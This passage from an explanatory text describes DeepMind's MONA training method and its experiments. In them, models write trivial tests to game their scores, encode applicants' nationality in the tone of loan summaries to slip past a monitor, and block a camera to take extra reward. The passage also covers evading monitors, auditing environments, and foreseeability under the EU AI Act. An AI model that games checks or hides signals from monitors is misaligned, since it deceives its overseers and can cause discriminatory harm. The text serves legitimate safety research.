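MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be, made without seeing what happens next:

reward(s, a) + approval(s, a).

The system can still learn to prepare for the future, but only by taking steps that the overseer can see are useful. It gains nothing from a step that pays off in a way the overseer didn't anticipate.

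The Google DeepMind researchers tested this with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model that Google has since replaced. The model read a programming problem, wrote tests for a solution, and then wrote code to pass its own tests. It earned one score for correct tests, even if they covered very little of the problem, and another for code that passed them. The table uses invented scores to show how the methods differ.

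| Choice at the first step | Score for the tests | Score for the code | What ordinary training rewards | What MONA rewards at the first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Trivial tests | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Under ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. Under MONA, it scored lower in training but did better on thorough tests that the researchers had withheld. They had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve, and they think this may have affected what it learned.

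In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only the summary to accept or reject the applicant. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always matched the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow matched it only 70 per cent of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably, described an otherwise identical English applicant's finances with more doubt, and then rejected the English applicant. Under MONA, the decisions didn't depend on nationality, and the model scored about as well as it could without using it.

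Farquhar and colleagues once accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way still hid nationality, so the monitor can't have been the main reason it did so. The researchers think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

The last experiment involved longer plans. An agent on a small grid had to push one of two boxes into a hole, and a camera ended the task as soon as it detected a box going in. Each box earned 1 point and each step subtracted 0.01. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera, then pushed both boxes into the hole. The agent trained with MONA pushed in one box and did not block the camera.

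*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined data that Farquhar and colleagues released from a neural-network version of this task. After ordinary training, the agent cheated in 91.5 per cent of runs. After MONA, it cheated in none and behaved as intended in 99.9 per cent. These results used a perfect approver, calculated from a policy already known to be good. Heath replaced it with approvers that had learned from examples, as a real overseer's software might. With the best of these, the agent still never cheated, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9 per cent of runs.

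Heath attributes this to too little training, since the agents had at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that usually fails at the task may not have learned enough to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approvers are safe.

MONA doesn't prevent exploits that take only one step. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. It could also earn approval by persuading the overseer that a bad step is good. MONA removes only the reward for multi-step exploits, so a system that learned to aim for them from another source might still pursue them.

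The drawback of MONA is that the system doesn't learn good plans that its overseer fails to appreciate. Professional commentators first took AlphaGo's move 37 for a mistake, and an overseer with the same opinion would have rated it poorly. Farquhar and colleagues prefer better monitoring to MONA for today's systems. They suggest MONA for cases where even a low rate of disguised failure would be unacceptable and nobody trusts the monitor to catch every failure.

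### Auditing the test environment

An overseer can also look for exploits in the environment before training a system there, or before trusting its scores. Random spot checks usually miss rare exploits, so running a search and inspecting the top results works much better. If the engineer watches the ten highest-scoring of her 50,000 robot designs for a minute each, she will almost certainly see one knock over the plant.

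Another method is to keep a second measure that isn't used in training. Farquhar and colleagues held back a set of thorough tests. This exposed the trivial tests, because the training score rose while the score on the thorough tests was poor. The engineer could likewise weigh the dust left on the carpet.

An overseer who finds a failure this way will be tempted to add the second measure to the training score. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with weak antibiotics, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. In their example, an agent earns money by sending malicious software. A scanner catches it at first, but if the scanner's alarms also reduce the agent's reward, the agent may learn to compress the software so that the scanner doesn't recognise it, and go on sending it undetected. Their loan experiment doesn't establish that this happens,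 since the model hid nationality even when the monitor rewarded mentioning it. But the reasoning fits what happened to Charles Ofria, whose self-copying programs evolved to get past his test.

Auditing has a much smaller downside than giving up unfamiliar plans, and it should probably come first. But an audit covers only the environment it examines, so auditing the mock supplier's website would not find the refund fault. The auditors also have to find the exploit before the system does, and a system that searches more extensively than they do may reach options they never saw.

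### Judging outcomes or judging plans

An overseer who judges outcomes doesn't need to understand how the system achieved them. This suits chess, where the result is easy to check. It works badly when the system can make a poor outcome look good, or when the harm is done before anyone can measure it. Judging plans beforehand avoids both problems, but the overseer may reject a good plan or approve a bad one.

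Combining the two, by trying a step out and approving it if the result is good, can bring the exploit back. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task. They had the model write a summary, gave the summary to a separate copy of the model that no longer learned, and approved the summary according to the copy's decision. The learning model again encoded nationality in the summary's tone, and the copy responded to the tone without having been trained to do so.

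Asking better forecasters to judge the plan can have the same effect. An overseer might set up a prediction market on how well each summary will score. Traders would be paid for predicting the score, not for judging whether the plan is acceptable. Those who noticed the hidden nationality would correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would approve the summary without learning why they were confident.

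Feedback from outcomes may still be useful. Farquhar and colleagues cite a proposal by Liang and colleagues (2025) to show overseers a simulation of what an AI's advice would lead to, so that they don't reward flattery. A user who likes pleasant advice when she reads it might prefer honest advice once she sees the simulated results. Farquhar and colleagues reply that other methods are better for such single-step problems, because feedback from outcomes makes multi-step exploits possible again.

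Which risk is greater depends on the task. If people can measure the result well and undo it easily, judging outcomes rejects fewer good ideas. For example, a company can let an agent propose strange routes for its delivery vans and count the late parcels. If an action can't be undone, the overseer must judge the plan, because the outcome comes too late to inform the decision.

### What could the provider have foreseen?

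Samuel's argument helps more with assigning responsibility than with preventing harm. If a machine's apparent intentions all come from what people told it to do, the people who built it can't blame the machine. But the law often holds people responsible only for what they could have foreseen, and a provider may have foreseen the kind of behaviour without foreseeing the specific act.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require providers of high-risk systems to identify and reduce "known and reasonably foreseeable" risks to health, safety and fundamental rights once the relevant rules take effect. High-risk systems include most software that assesses people's creditworthiness. The duty covers risks from using a system as intended and from foreseeable misuse, which the Act defines in terms of human behaviour or interaction with other systems. An exploit that credit-scoring software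 finds while a bank is using it as intended can therefore fall within the provider's duty even if nobody has misused the software.

The Act doesn't define "reasonably foreseeable". If a provider sold a lending system that behaved like the model in the loan experiment, nobody could have listed in advance the phrases it would use to express doubt about English applicants. But a provider that trains a system on data in which nationality predicts the right decision can foresee that the system may use nationality in some way. The provider can also test for this without knowing how the system does it, as Farquhar and colleagues did, by changing only the applicant's nationality and checking whether the decisions change.

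British courts have dealt with a similar distinction in compensation claims. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps around an open manhole in Edinburgh. A lamp fell in, the paraffin exploded, and an eight-year-old boy was severely burned. The House of Lords held the defendant liable because burns from the lamps were foreseeable, even though nobody could have expected an explosion. A year later, in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*, a cover slipped into a vat of molten liquid, which erupted shortly afterwards and burned a worker. The Court of Appeal accepted that someone might have foreseen a splash, but the worker lost because the court treated the eruption as a different kind of accident.

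In both cases, someone could have foreseen burns of some sort, so the result depended on how broadly the judges described the kind. These decisions don't bind anyone interpreting the AI Act, but the same question will arise there. If the kind is "the system will do something that raises its score", every exploit is foreseeable and the word "reasonably" excludes nothing, whereas almost nothing is foreseeable if the kind is "the system will describe an English teacher's debts in a doubtful tone". "The system will use nationality by some indirect route" seems about right, because it is narrow enough to test for and broad enough to cover routes nobody has imagined. The Act supports this practical reading, since it limits the provider's duty to risks that better design, development or technical information could reasonably reduce.

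The Act also requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to stop it and to watch for unexpected performance. Being able to stop a system isn't enough, as Wiener's patient with sound muscles shows. A bank using the lending system would need to see how decisions vary across nationalities, because an employee who reads one plausible summary at a time has no reason to stop the system.

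Published research also changes what a provider can reasonably foresee. Before anyone had reported that ordinary training could teach a language model to hide nationality in the tone of a summary, a provider might have argued that the idea was far-fetched. That argument has been much harder to make since 2025, even for a provider whose own system hides nationality in some other way.
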